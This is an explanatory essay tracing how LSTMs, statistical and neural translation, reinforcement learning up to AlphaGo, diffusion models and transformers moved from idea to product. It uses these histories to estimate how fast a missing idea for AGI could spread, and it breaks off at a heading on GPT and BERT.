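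Beaufays (2015) reported in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* that Google was using LSTM networks to transcribe voicemail by August 2015. That September, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) announced a version for voice search in *Google voice search*. It used a new training method that required the right sequence of sounds but did not fix when each one had to appear. The network learned to delay its output by about 300 milliseconds, because hearing a little more made its predictions more accurate. This was too slow for users, so the team had to train it not to delay before launch. LSTM took 18 years to get from idea to voice search.

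### Statistical translation and Google Translate

Researchers at IBM applied the same reasoning to translation in papers published between 1988 and 1993. To translate a French sentence f, their system looks for the English sentence e that maximises

P(f | e) × P(e).

The first term is the translation model, which measures how well the words correspond. The second is a language model, as in speech recognition. Suppose the French is "la maison bleue". The simplest IBM translation model ignores word order, so it gives "the house blue" and "the blue house" the same score. The language model gives "the blue house" a higher score because it is far more common in English. Separating the two models helps because only the translation model needs pairs of translated sentences, while the language model can be trained on any English text.

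The translation model learns which words correspond without using a dictionary. Suppose it has two sentence pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first, it splits each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "La" and "the" appear together in both pairs, so after one round the estimated probability that "the" translates as "la" is 0.5, against 0.25 each for "maison" and "fleur". The probability that "house" translates as "maison" is also 0.5, so the model now matches "maison" more strongly with "house" than with "the". After a second round, "the" translates as "la" with probability 0.6, and "house" as "maison" with probability 0.57. Further rounds raise both probabilities. Later systems worked with phrases instead of single words.

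Google had offered translation since 2001, using bought-in software that was not very good. In 2003 some of its engineers recruited Franz Och, a researcher on statistical translation who doubted at first that the method would work at Google's scale. In 2005 the company entered a government evaluation open to universities, government laboratories and companies worldwide (Och, *The machines do the translating*, 2005). Its results were strong, but according to Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), the system took 40 hours on 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later it could translate a sentence in less than a second.

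Google's statistical translation system went live for Chinese in early 2006, and then for Arabic. Och (2006) explained in *Statistical machine translation live* that the system had learned from billions of words. Many of those words came from translated web pages and the millions of books Google was scanning. According to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), MapReduce, Google's software for spreading a calculation across many machines, was even more important than this data. By 2012 Google Translate had more than 200 million users a month.

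### The neural translators of 1997

Two Spanish groups built neural translators in 1997, almost ten years before Google's statistical system went public. In *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal (1997) trained a recurrent network to translate between Spanish and English descriptions of circles, squares and triangles. It read the source words in order and produced the translation one word at a time. The vocabulary was about 30 words. On the hardest task, with 3,000 sentence pairs for training, the network translated 98.4% of 6,000 new sentences exactly, compared with 48.7% for the best rival method.

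The network, though, took days or even weeks to train with only 80,360 connections, while its rival took minutes. Ordinary text has a vocabulary thousands of times larger than the network's. *Statistical Machine Translation* (2017) finds the 1997 designs strikingly similar to those that dominated twenty years later, but notes that nobody could train them on enough data for anything beyond toy examples. Researchers dropped the approach, and from about 2006 they used neural networks as components inside statistical systems, for instance to choose between candidate translations.

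The full neural approach returned in 2014, when Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published the sequence-to-sequence method. One LSTM network reads the source sentence and a second writes the translation. The first network has to pass the whole sentence to the second as a fixed-length list of numbers, and translations of long sentences were poor. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this limit in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their method, attention, lets the second network use the first one's values for every source word and give most weight to the relevant ones.

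Neural translation systems matched the best phrase-based ones on some research benchmarks in 2014 and moved slightly ahead in 2015. In the field's main annual contest, however, the only neural system entered in 2015 lost to phrase-based systems. By 2017 most entries were neural, and most of those beat the older systems, according to *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020).

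### Google's switch in 2016

Google began its neural translation project in September 2015 and expected it to take three years. It took 13.5 months, according to Schuster (2017) in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*. Chinese to English went live in September 2016. By November the system translated eight languages, including Chinese, to and from English, and by August 2017 it covered 97.

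The delay before that had practical causes. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, write that earlier neural translators were slow, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left out part of a sentence. The team split rare words into common fragments, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud", using a technique from Google's work on Japanese and Korean speech recognition. To make the network accurate enough, they used eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Simple stacks of LSTM layers barely worked at six layers and worked very poorly beyond eight, so the team added each layer's input to its output, which gives derivatives a direct route back through the network.

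Translating one sentence took 10 seconds at first. Better algorithms and Google's TPUs, chips it had designed for neural networks, reduced this to 0.2 seconds in two months. Training took about a week on roughly 100 GPUs and used some 300 million sentence pairs.

Wu and colleagues report that the neural system made 60% fewer translation errors on average than the phrase-based system it replaced. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) reports reductions of 55% to 85% for several major language pairs. Both figures come from people's ratings of single sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, so they are poor evidence about whole documents, and the 60% figure comes from simple sentences. But the improvement was large enough for Google to move all its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million requests a day, to the new system at launch.

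### Moving the start of the clock

| Method | Idea | Demonstration | First product | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models for speech | 1974 | by 1987, in Sphinx | by the late 1990s, in dictation software | 2000s, in telephone services |
| Neural acoustic models | late 1980s | 2010, on Bing voice search | 2012, in Microsoft's video search | 2012, on Android phones |
| LSTM networks | 1997 | about 2014, on speech and translation | by 2015, in voicemail transcription | 2015, in Google voice search |
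| Statistical translation | 1988 | by 2005, in a government evaluation | by 2006, in Google Translate | by 2012, in Google Translate |
| Neural translation | 1997 | 2014 to 2015, on research benchmarks | by 2016, in Google Translate | 2016 to 2017, in Google Translate |

Counting from the original idea to a product, neural methods took about as long as statistical ones. Neural speech recognition took more than 20 years, much like hidden Markov models, and neural translation took 19 years, compared with 18 for statistical translation. The figures usually given are about two decades for statistical methods and two years for neural ones, but the first is measured from the idea and the second from the demonstration.

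Statistical systems weren't consistently slower than neural ones to get from demonstration to product, either. Google's statistical translator had a strong showing in 2005 and launched publicly in 2006, at least as fast as its neural successor. The lag would be longer if an earlier evaluation counts as the demonstration. Dictation took longer, with about ten years between Sphinx and software that people could use at home.

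The cases divide better by whether the new method replaced part of an existing product. Google Translate already had users when the statistical system arrived in 2006, and it had many more by 2016. Voice search was already running on phones in 2012. In all three cases the company had data, computers and a way to compare the new system with the old one, and users did not have to learn anything new. Baker's company had to build a product from nothing and wait for desktop computers to become fast enough. There are too few cases to separate those two causes, but in every case with a short lag, the new method replaced part of an existing product.

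For AGI, this suggests that a missing idea could reach the public within a year or two of being shown to work, provided it fits into the AI products people already use. It gives much less reason to expect that the idea will be shown to work quickly. The 1997 translator had a sound design and excellent results on 30 words, but 17 years passed before anyone showed that the approach worked on ordinary text.

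## Reinforcement learning, from temporal-difference learning to AlphaGo

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions and occasionally receives a number, called the reward, that is higher when things have gone well. Speech recognisers and translation systems learn instead from examples that include the right answer. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from rewards in 1959, and the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The 57 years between them do not measure how long a single idea took to become working technology, because AlphaGo's networks did not learn by Samuel's method and AlphaGo was never a product.

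### Learning from the next prediction

Rewards often come late. A backgammon player makes dozens of moves before winning or losing, and it is hard to tell which of them deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning gives every state s (here, a position on the board) a value V(s), which estimates the reward still to come. After each move, the program corrects the value of the position it has just left:

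V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s′ is the next position and r is any reward from the move. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

An example from Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, shows why this can work better than waiting for the result. Suppose a program reaches a new position and rates it at 0.5, an even chance of winning. The next position is a familiar one that has led to a win only 10% of the time. This time the program gets lucky and wins. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no reward until the end of the game, the new value is

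0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

A program that learned only from final results would compare its estimate of 0.5 with the win, which counts as 1, and raise the estimate to 0.55. The temporal-difference update moves the estimate in the right direction because the figure of 0.1 summarizes many earlier games.

Sutton names Samuel's program as the earliest use of temporal-difference learning. For three decades after that program, researchers used the method only inside larger systems and had no theory of why it worked. Sutton studied it on its own and proved that it reaches the right predictions in some special cases.

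To choose a move using V, a program has to work out which position each move leads to. The rules of backgammon make this easy, but a program facing an unfamiliar video game has no such rules. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins set out in a 1989 thesis, gets around this by learning a value for each action a in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose a program rates "move left" at 2, moves left, scores one point, and rates its best next action at 3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new value is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.7 − 2) = 2.17. The formula uses the best next action even if the program goes on to take a different one, so the program can experiment at random and still learn the value of playing well.

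### TD-Gammon

At IBM, Gerald Tesauro combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network that estimated the outcome of a game from a backgammon position. The program chose the legal move with the highest estimate. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that the program played both sides itself, starting from random weights. Its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Each correction to the network's estimates also applied to earlier positions, multiplied by a factor λ for each move back. If λ were 0.7, a position three moves back would get about a third of the correction (0.7³).

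After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units and only the raw board as input played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The network became much stronger when Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features. In late 1991, version 1.0 lost to world-class players by 13 points over 51 games. Version 2.1 later lost to a former world champion by one point over 40 games. Tech Monitor reported that the program ran on one IBM workstation.

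Short matches are weak evidence of a program's strength in a game with dice. A program called BKG beat the world champion in one in 1979, although it was weaker than TD-Gammon 1.0. The change in how people played is better evidence of TD-Gammon's strength. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played the same risky move on certain opening rolls. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments.

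Researchers then tried temporal-difference learning on chess, Go and Othello. Some early results were encouraging, but none were comparable to TD-Gammon's. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) wrote that TD-Gammon "stands alone", and they suspected that the reason was backgammon itself. To test this, they trained a network with 3,980 weights without temporal-difference learning or backpropagation. They made small random changes to the weights and, if the altered network beat the original, moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the altered ones. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program. It played far worse than TD-Gammon, so the experiment does not show that Tesauro's method was unimportant. But such a crude method would fail on most problems of this size, so its partial success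 suggests that backgammon is unusually easy to learn through self-play.

Tesauro had already suggested why learning through self-play suited backgammon better than chess or Go. The dice push a program into positions it would never have chosen, and they help ensure that even random games end. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, and simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are enough to beat a typical beginner. Chess and Go have no dice, so a program playing itself can keep repeating a narrow range of games. The value of a piece in these games also depends much more on the pieces around it.

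### Random games and Atari screens

Go programs improved by a different route. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging a position. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006, does not need one. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe four steps that the program repeats as often as time allows:

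1. Follow the tree of moves explored so far down to one of its end positions.
2. Play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the record of every position on the path.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

If the program wins 73% of random games after move A and 54% after move B, A looks better. The program finally plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are a more reliable sign than 7 wins in 10.

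In 2009, a program of this type called Fuego beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full 19-by-19 board, the best programs in 2014 still played only at the level of strong amateurs, and progress had slowed.

Meanwhile DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, went back to Tesauro's design for TD-Gammon to see what two decades of faster hardware and better networks might add. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes how the team used Q-learning to train a convolutional network that took in the raw pixels of 1980s video games and chose the joystick actions. The program stored its past experience and trained on random samples of it, rather than on long runs of nearly identical screens. In 2015 the team reported human-level play in the journal *Nature*. A few games remained difficult, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success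 across a set of 57 games to 2020.

The Atari program came about 21 years after TD-Gammon, close to the 23 years between the postcode reader and AlexNet. It appeared a year after AlexNet, and its team credited recent progress in vision and speech for their approach. Much of the delay was probably due to the lack of deep networks that worked, rather than the lack of a better theory of rewards.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

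*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combined tree search with two kinds of convolutional network. The team first trained a policy network to predict an expert's next move, using about 30 million positions from human games. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy through self-play, making the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. Without looking ahead, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

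AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone. The team replaced these games with 30 million from self-play and took one position from each. The network learned from the final result of each game, not from the next prediction, so it did not use the temporal-difference update.

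During a game, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has Q = 0.30, P = 0.6 and N = 11, and move B has Q = 0.25, P = 0.3 and N = 1. If the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N), A scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and B scores 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average result. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often.

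Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with parts removed, using a rating scale where a 230-point lead means a 79% chance of winning. The single-machine version scored 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the best earlier program. Without the value network, AlphaGo scored 2,416. Its search used the policy network trained only on human games, which worked better there than the copy trained further by self-play. Imitating people and searching were therefore enough to beat every earlier program. Reinforcement learning contributed through the value network, which added 474 points. AlphaGo probably needed those points to beat Fan Hui, the European champion, who was rated 2,908.

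AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015 and won the formal match 5–0, though he won two of five faster informal games. It used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs for the match, after training for about a month on 50 GPUs. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol 4–1. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, Lee's only win came in the fourth game, after he had lost the match. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Okun reported from that event that this version had trained entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves.

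### What experts expected

Many people thought a Go program that could beat the best human players was far off. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the New York Times in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer, but it took 19. David Levy, who had correctly predicted that a chess program would beat the world champion in 1997, expected a Go program to do the same in about 2035. He admitted the error in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, published a month before the Lee Sedol match. Levy had reasoned that strong players can't explain why a move is good, so programmers could not extract their knowledge. AlphaGo did not need those explanations because it learned from the moves themselves.

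Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) put the usual expert forecast at "at least another 10 years". Silver and colleagues cite works from 2000, 2002 and 2014 for a similar belief. A forecast of at least a decade would have been correct in 2000 or 2002, but wrong by about nine years in 2014. In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues, who had built Fuego, wrote only that programs would "eventually" match the best players. University of Alberta course notes date DeepMind's paper on predicting expert moves with deep networks to December 2014, ten months before the Fan Hui match.

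Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, correctly predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years. But he expected it to search more than 100 trillion positions per second, half a million times as many as Deep Blue. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

Experts have also been much too optimistic. Hsu notes that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Hut's forecast is famous partly because it was so wrong. These cases show that forecasts are often wrong by decades, but not that experts usually underestimate the pace of progress.

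### Which date ends the wait

| Method | Idea | Demonstration | First product | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | 1959 | 1992, in backgammon | by 1995, in backgammon software | unclear |
| Q-learning | 1989 | 2013, on Atari games | unclear | unclear |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | by 2009, on small Go boards | by 2015, in commercial Go programs | unclear |
| AlphaGo's networks and search | by 2015 | 2015, against Fan Hui | none | none |

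Temporal-difference learning was used in commercial products soon after its demonstration. According to Pollack and Blair, IBM kept TD-Gammon's weights secret, using them only to help sell an operating system, and others copied the method commercially. But a backgammon program was a narrow application of a method its inventors hoped would be general.

The date when reinforcement learning as a whole reached mass use depends on what counts as mass use. YouTube was using it to choose some of its recommendations by 2019, though recommender systems also work without it. Google has used DeepMind's software to manage cooling in its data centres, but that is use by one company, not a whole industry. ChatGPT, whose training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, came out in late 2022, and its users benefit from the method without running it themselves. The lag from demonstration to mass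 use is 4 years if measured from AlphaGo to YouTube's recommendations, and 30 years if measured from TD-Gammon to ChatGPT. Measured from Samuel's program, it is at least 60 years with either end date.

Reinforcement learning succeeded in games long before other uses because games are easier to practise. In 1992 Tesauro hoped for applications in manufacturing, navigation and financial trading. By 1995 he had recognised that a program can play any number of games inside a computer but has only one history of a financial market to learn from. AlphaGo's value network needed 30 million games, and no factory can repeat a process that many times to find out what works. If the missing idea for AGI also depends on practice, a spectacular result in a simulated world could come long before a system that works outside it.

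## Diffusion models, from a 2015 theory paper to mass-market image generation in 2022

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. The method first appeared in a 2015 paper that drew on the physics of how ink spreads through water. By 2022, millions of people were using it to turn written descriptions into pictures. Few researchers worked on it for most of that time, although their computers could have run a small version.

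### How diffusion works

Training begins with the easy direction, from image to noise. The computer stores each pixel as a number between −1 and 1. At every step t it shrinks all the pixels slightly and adds a little random noise, whose variance is βₜ. It can skip straight to the result of t steps with the formula

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε,

where x₀ is the original image, xₜ is the noisy one and ε is random noise with a typical size of 1. ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps, so it falls from almost 1 towards 0. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps and let β rise from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the image after 500 steps is 0.28x₀ + 0.96ε. After 1,000 steps the weight on the original is about 0.006, and practically nothing is left but noise.

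A neural network then learns to work out what noise the computer added. Its training loss is

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖².

ε_θ(xₜ, t) is the network's prediction of the noise, given the noisy image and the step number, and θ stands for the network's weights. The double bars and the square mean "add up the squared differences over all pixels". The average runs over training images, steps and random draws of noise.

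A pixel with an original value of 0.5 and a noise value of −1 becomes 0.28 × 0.5 − 0.96 = −0.82 after 500 steps. If the network predicts −0.9 for the noise, which is nearly right, solving the first formula for the original pixel gives (−0.82 + 0.96 × 0.9) / 0.28 ≈ 0.16 instead of 0.5. A small error in the noise becomes a large error in the image because so little of the original is left.

This is why generation also goes in small steps. The computer starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies

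xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε_θ(xₜ, t)] / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜz,

where z is fresh random noise and σₜ sets its size. At step 500, this subtracts only about 1% of the predicted noise. Large shapes emerge first and details last. The price is that one image takes 1,000 runs of the network.

### Five years in the shadow of adversarial networks

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues used the same noising step as the 2020 version, and the same number of steps in most of their image experiments. They also released their code. On handwritten digits, their model scored 317 bits on a measure of how well a model matches the data, close to the best rival's 325. It did less well on colour photographs. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein recalled squinting at the first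 outputs and thinking that one coloured blob looked like a truck.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced a rival method, the generative adversarial network (GAN), a year earlier in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other classifies images as real or generated. GANs were hard to train and could leave out much of the variety in their training data, so a GAN trained on many kinds of animal might generate only dogs. But GANs produced better-looking images than diffusion models and needed only one run of the network per image. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine of the diffusion paper, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting."

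Song and Ermon (2019) made the next advance without having read the 2015 paper. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, they trained a network to estimate the score, the direction in which to change an image's pixels to make the image more probable. They found that this worked best with noise added at many different levels. The calculation is almost the same as in diffusion, since the score is the predicted noise divided by −√(1 − ᾱₜ). Their model set a record on one measure of image quality, though it too was slow. Yang Song, then a doctoral student at Stanford, learned of diffusion models when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after their paper came out.

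### A simpler loss and a better network

Jonathan Ho saw the connection between the two lines of work and combined them in 2020. He told Quanta Magazine that he knew he needed great-looking samples to get other researchers' attention. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so a lower score means a closer match. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, Ho's model scored 3.17, compared with 3.26 for the best GAN that also worked without category labels.

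Ho and colleagues also trained the same network with different recipes:

| The network predicts | Variance of each step | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| a slightly less noisy image | learned | full bound | 23.69 |
| a slightly less noisy image | fixed | full bound | 13.22 |
| the noise | fixed | full bound | 13.51 |
| the noise | fixed | simple | 3.17 |

The first recipe is closest to the 2015 one. The "full bound" is the 2015 loss, a limit on how probable the model makes the training images. It gives heavy weight to removing the last traces of noise, which people can hardly see. The simple loss drops those weights, so training puts more emphasis on noisier images, where the task is harder. Predicting the noise made no real difference until Ho's team combined it with the simple loss.

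The network was also new, a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts between layers of the same size. Several of its parts dated from 2016 to 2018, including one from the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The network probably helped a lot, since even the worst recipe in the table did slightly better than Song and Ermon's 25.32, but the paper reports no test of the new loss on the 2015 network.

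None of this took much computing. The CIFAR-10 model trained in 10.6 hours on hardware similar to eight V100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs of the time. On chips a tenth as fast, the same run would have taken about four and a half days.

### Overtaking GANs on large photographs

GANs still led on bigger images. For photographs of cats at 256 by 256 pixels, Ho's model had an FID of 19.75, against 6.93 for a leading GAN. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suspected that this was partly because researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs. The two OpenAI researchers set out to refine diffusion models in the same way, testing changes to the U-Net one by one.

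They also added guidance. A separate network learns to classify noisy images, and each step of generation shifts the image in a way that raises the probability the classifier assigns to the desired category, such as "corgi". On ImageNet photographs, guidance cut the FID from 10.94 to 4.59, compared with 6.95 for the best GAN. The 2015 paper already contained the mathematics for guidance.

The winning model used 962 V100-days of training, compared with an estimated 128 to 256 for the GAN. Better design was enough to beat the GAN without this extra compute, since a version that generated small images and then enlarged them scored 4.93 after 126 V100-days.

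### Compressed images and written prompts

Generating images with such a model was still slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that generating 50,000 images took about five days on one A100, a newer Nvidia GPU, or almost nine seconds per image. Much of the computation went into fine detail that viewers would never notice.

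Latent diffusion avoids most of this work. First, one network learns to compress images into a small grid of numbers, and another learns to restore them. Diffusion then runs only on this grid, and the second network restores the image once at the end. Compressing a 256-by-256-pixel image eightfold in each direction reduces 65,536 positions to 1,024. In a test with one GPU and the same number of training steps, the model working on compressed images had an FID 38 points lower than the one working on pixels. Compressing 32-fold lost too much information. The team trained the compression stage partly with an adversarial network, the rival method that diffusion replaced.

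The same paper also presented a model that generated images from text descriptions. It used attention, the method from machine translation, to relate each part of the image to the relevant words. The model had 1.45 billion parameters and was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. It scored 12.63 on a standard set of captioned photographs, where lower is better. GLIDE, a diffusion model that OpenAI developed at about the same time, scored 12.24 with four times as many parameters. Adding text improved the usefulness of the pictures more than their quality, because people could now request a picture by describing it.

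### The 2022 releases

OpenAI introduced its diffusion-based generator DALL·E 2 in the spring of 2022, at first to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced paid access on July 20, at $15 for 115 prompts, and promised to invite a million people from the waiting list. When the company dropped the list in September, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Both figures had about doubled by November 3, when OpenAI opened the system to other companies' software, according to its *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Analytics India Magazine's *The Physics of AI Art* lists DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, another diffusion-based generator, among the year's highlights.

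Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI released in August, was a latent diffusion model that anyone could download. By October, developers had downloaded it 200,000 times, according to company figures in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion startup Stability AI raises 101 million*. Stability AI's own website had over a million users, but the company claimed more than ten million a day across all channels. The claim accompanied a funding announcement and is hard to check. If it is roughly right, most people using Stable Diffusion two months after its release did so through products that others had built.

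Diffusion has since spread well beyond still pictures. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, list video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasts among its uses. In mid-2025 Quanta Magazine (2025) still called it the backbone of image tools such as DALL·E and Imagen. In August 2026 Stability AI counted more than 350 million downloads of its Stable Diffusion models. Diffusion has spread less in text, where most chatbots still write one word or word fragment at a time, although the 2015 paper already had a version for strings of zeros and ones.

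### Neglect, missing ideas and missing compute

A shortage of computing power explains little of the delay between 2015 and 2020. A university group could have afforded Ho's CIFAR-10 run in 2015, even on much slower chips. Computing power mattered more between 2020 and 2022, when the images became larger and the models had to serve the public.

Missing ideas explain more of the delay. A researcher who returned to diffusion in 2016 would not have had all the parts of Ho's network. Those parts had been published by the end of 2018, and the simple loss only required dropping some weights from an existing formula. Neglect therefore accounts for at least a year or two of the delay, and for almost five years if the 2015 network would have done nearly as well with the new loss.

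The pace after 2020 suggests that neglect caused much of the earlier delay. Within 18 months of Ho producing images that other researchers admired, they had surpassed GANs, generated images from text and greatly reduced the computation required. Much of what they used, including guidance, had been available for years.

It was reasonable to neglect diffusion models in 2015, when GANs were faster and made better pictures. GANs may never have been a dead end. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) reports that a GAN with 166 million parameters produced results comparable to those of a diffusion model with 675 million, using less computation per image. Some of the GANs' earlier lead came from researchers continuing to work on them, and diffusion may have later gained in the same way as researchers moved to it.

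| Method | Idea | Demonstration | First product | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2021, on ImageNet photographs | 2022, in DALL·E 2 | 2022, in DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion |
| Latent diffusion | 2021 | 2021, on ImageNet photographs | 2022, in Stable Diffusion | 2022, in Stable Diffusion |

Diffusion models took six years to get from idea to demonstration and about one more to reach a product. Speech recognition and translation moved from demonstration to product just as quickly, but in those fields the new method replaced part of a service people already used. DALL·E 2 had no existing service to join, but it was easy to offer to the public because it ran on OpenAI's computers and users needed only a web browser.

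The history of diffusion models raises the possibility that the idea missing for AGI has already been published. If so, the remaining wait depends on when somebody gets results good enough to draw in other researchers. That could happen next year, or the paper could go unread for another decade. In 2015, the blurred pictures of trucks that diffusion models produced gave little indication of how long the wait would be.

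## The five years from the transformer to ChatGPT

Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017, and it soon became the standard basis for large language models, without the years of neglect that diffusion models went through. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five years and five months after the transformer paper. If most of that time was spent training bigger models, the next big idea could reach the public sooner, because AI companies now have the computers. The wait would shrink less if the time was also spent finding further ideas and working out what to offer the public.

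### How attention works

Attention updates a network's representation of one word using the words around it. In the sentence "banks lend money", the word "banks" could refer to companies or to the sides of rivers, and the other two words settle which. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, give the calculation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables holding these lists for all the words, and d_k is the length of a key. To update "banks", the network scores each word by multiplying the query for "banks" by that word's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It divides these scores by √d_k, because very large scores would leave almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides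 each result by the sum of them all, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the query for "banks" is (2, 0, 1, 0), so d_k = 4, and each word's value is a single number that measures how closely that word relates to finance.

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banks | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| lend | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
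| money | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

The new number for "banks" is the weighted sum of the values, about 0.91, so the network now represents the word as a financial term. In a real network, the values are long lists of numbers, and training sets the weights that produce all three lists. Each layer also runs several of these calculations side by side.

Attention dates from 2014, when it helped recurrent networks translate. The transformer dropped the recurrent network and relied on attention to relate words. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that a few earlier models had also used attention without a recurrent network.

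### Why a transformer trains in parallel

A recurrent network can't process the third word of a text until it has finished the second. A text of 1,000 words therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, no matter how many calculations the chip can do at once. In a transformer, each layer needs only the output of the layer below, so the layer can process all 1,000 words together.

Processing words in parallel matters most in training. A language model learns to predict the next word, and the training text already contains the right answers. From "banks lend money", a transformer can learn to predict "lend" from "banks" and "money" from "banks lend" in the same pass. To stop it from looking ahead, the software sets the attention scores for later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The advantage disappears when the model writes new text, because it must produce each word before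 using it to choose the next.

Attention compares every word with every other word. For n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, the work in an attention layer grows with n² × d. In a recurrent layer, it grows with n × d². With 50 words and d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as much work as a recurrent layer. Beyond 512 words it needs more, though a GPU can still do the work in parallel.

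The large transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the best earlier system. It trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs. A smaller version trained in 12 hours and also beat every earlier system. It used about a seventh of the compute needed to train a single model of Google's 2016 translator.

### GPT, BERT and Google Search

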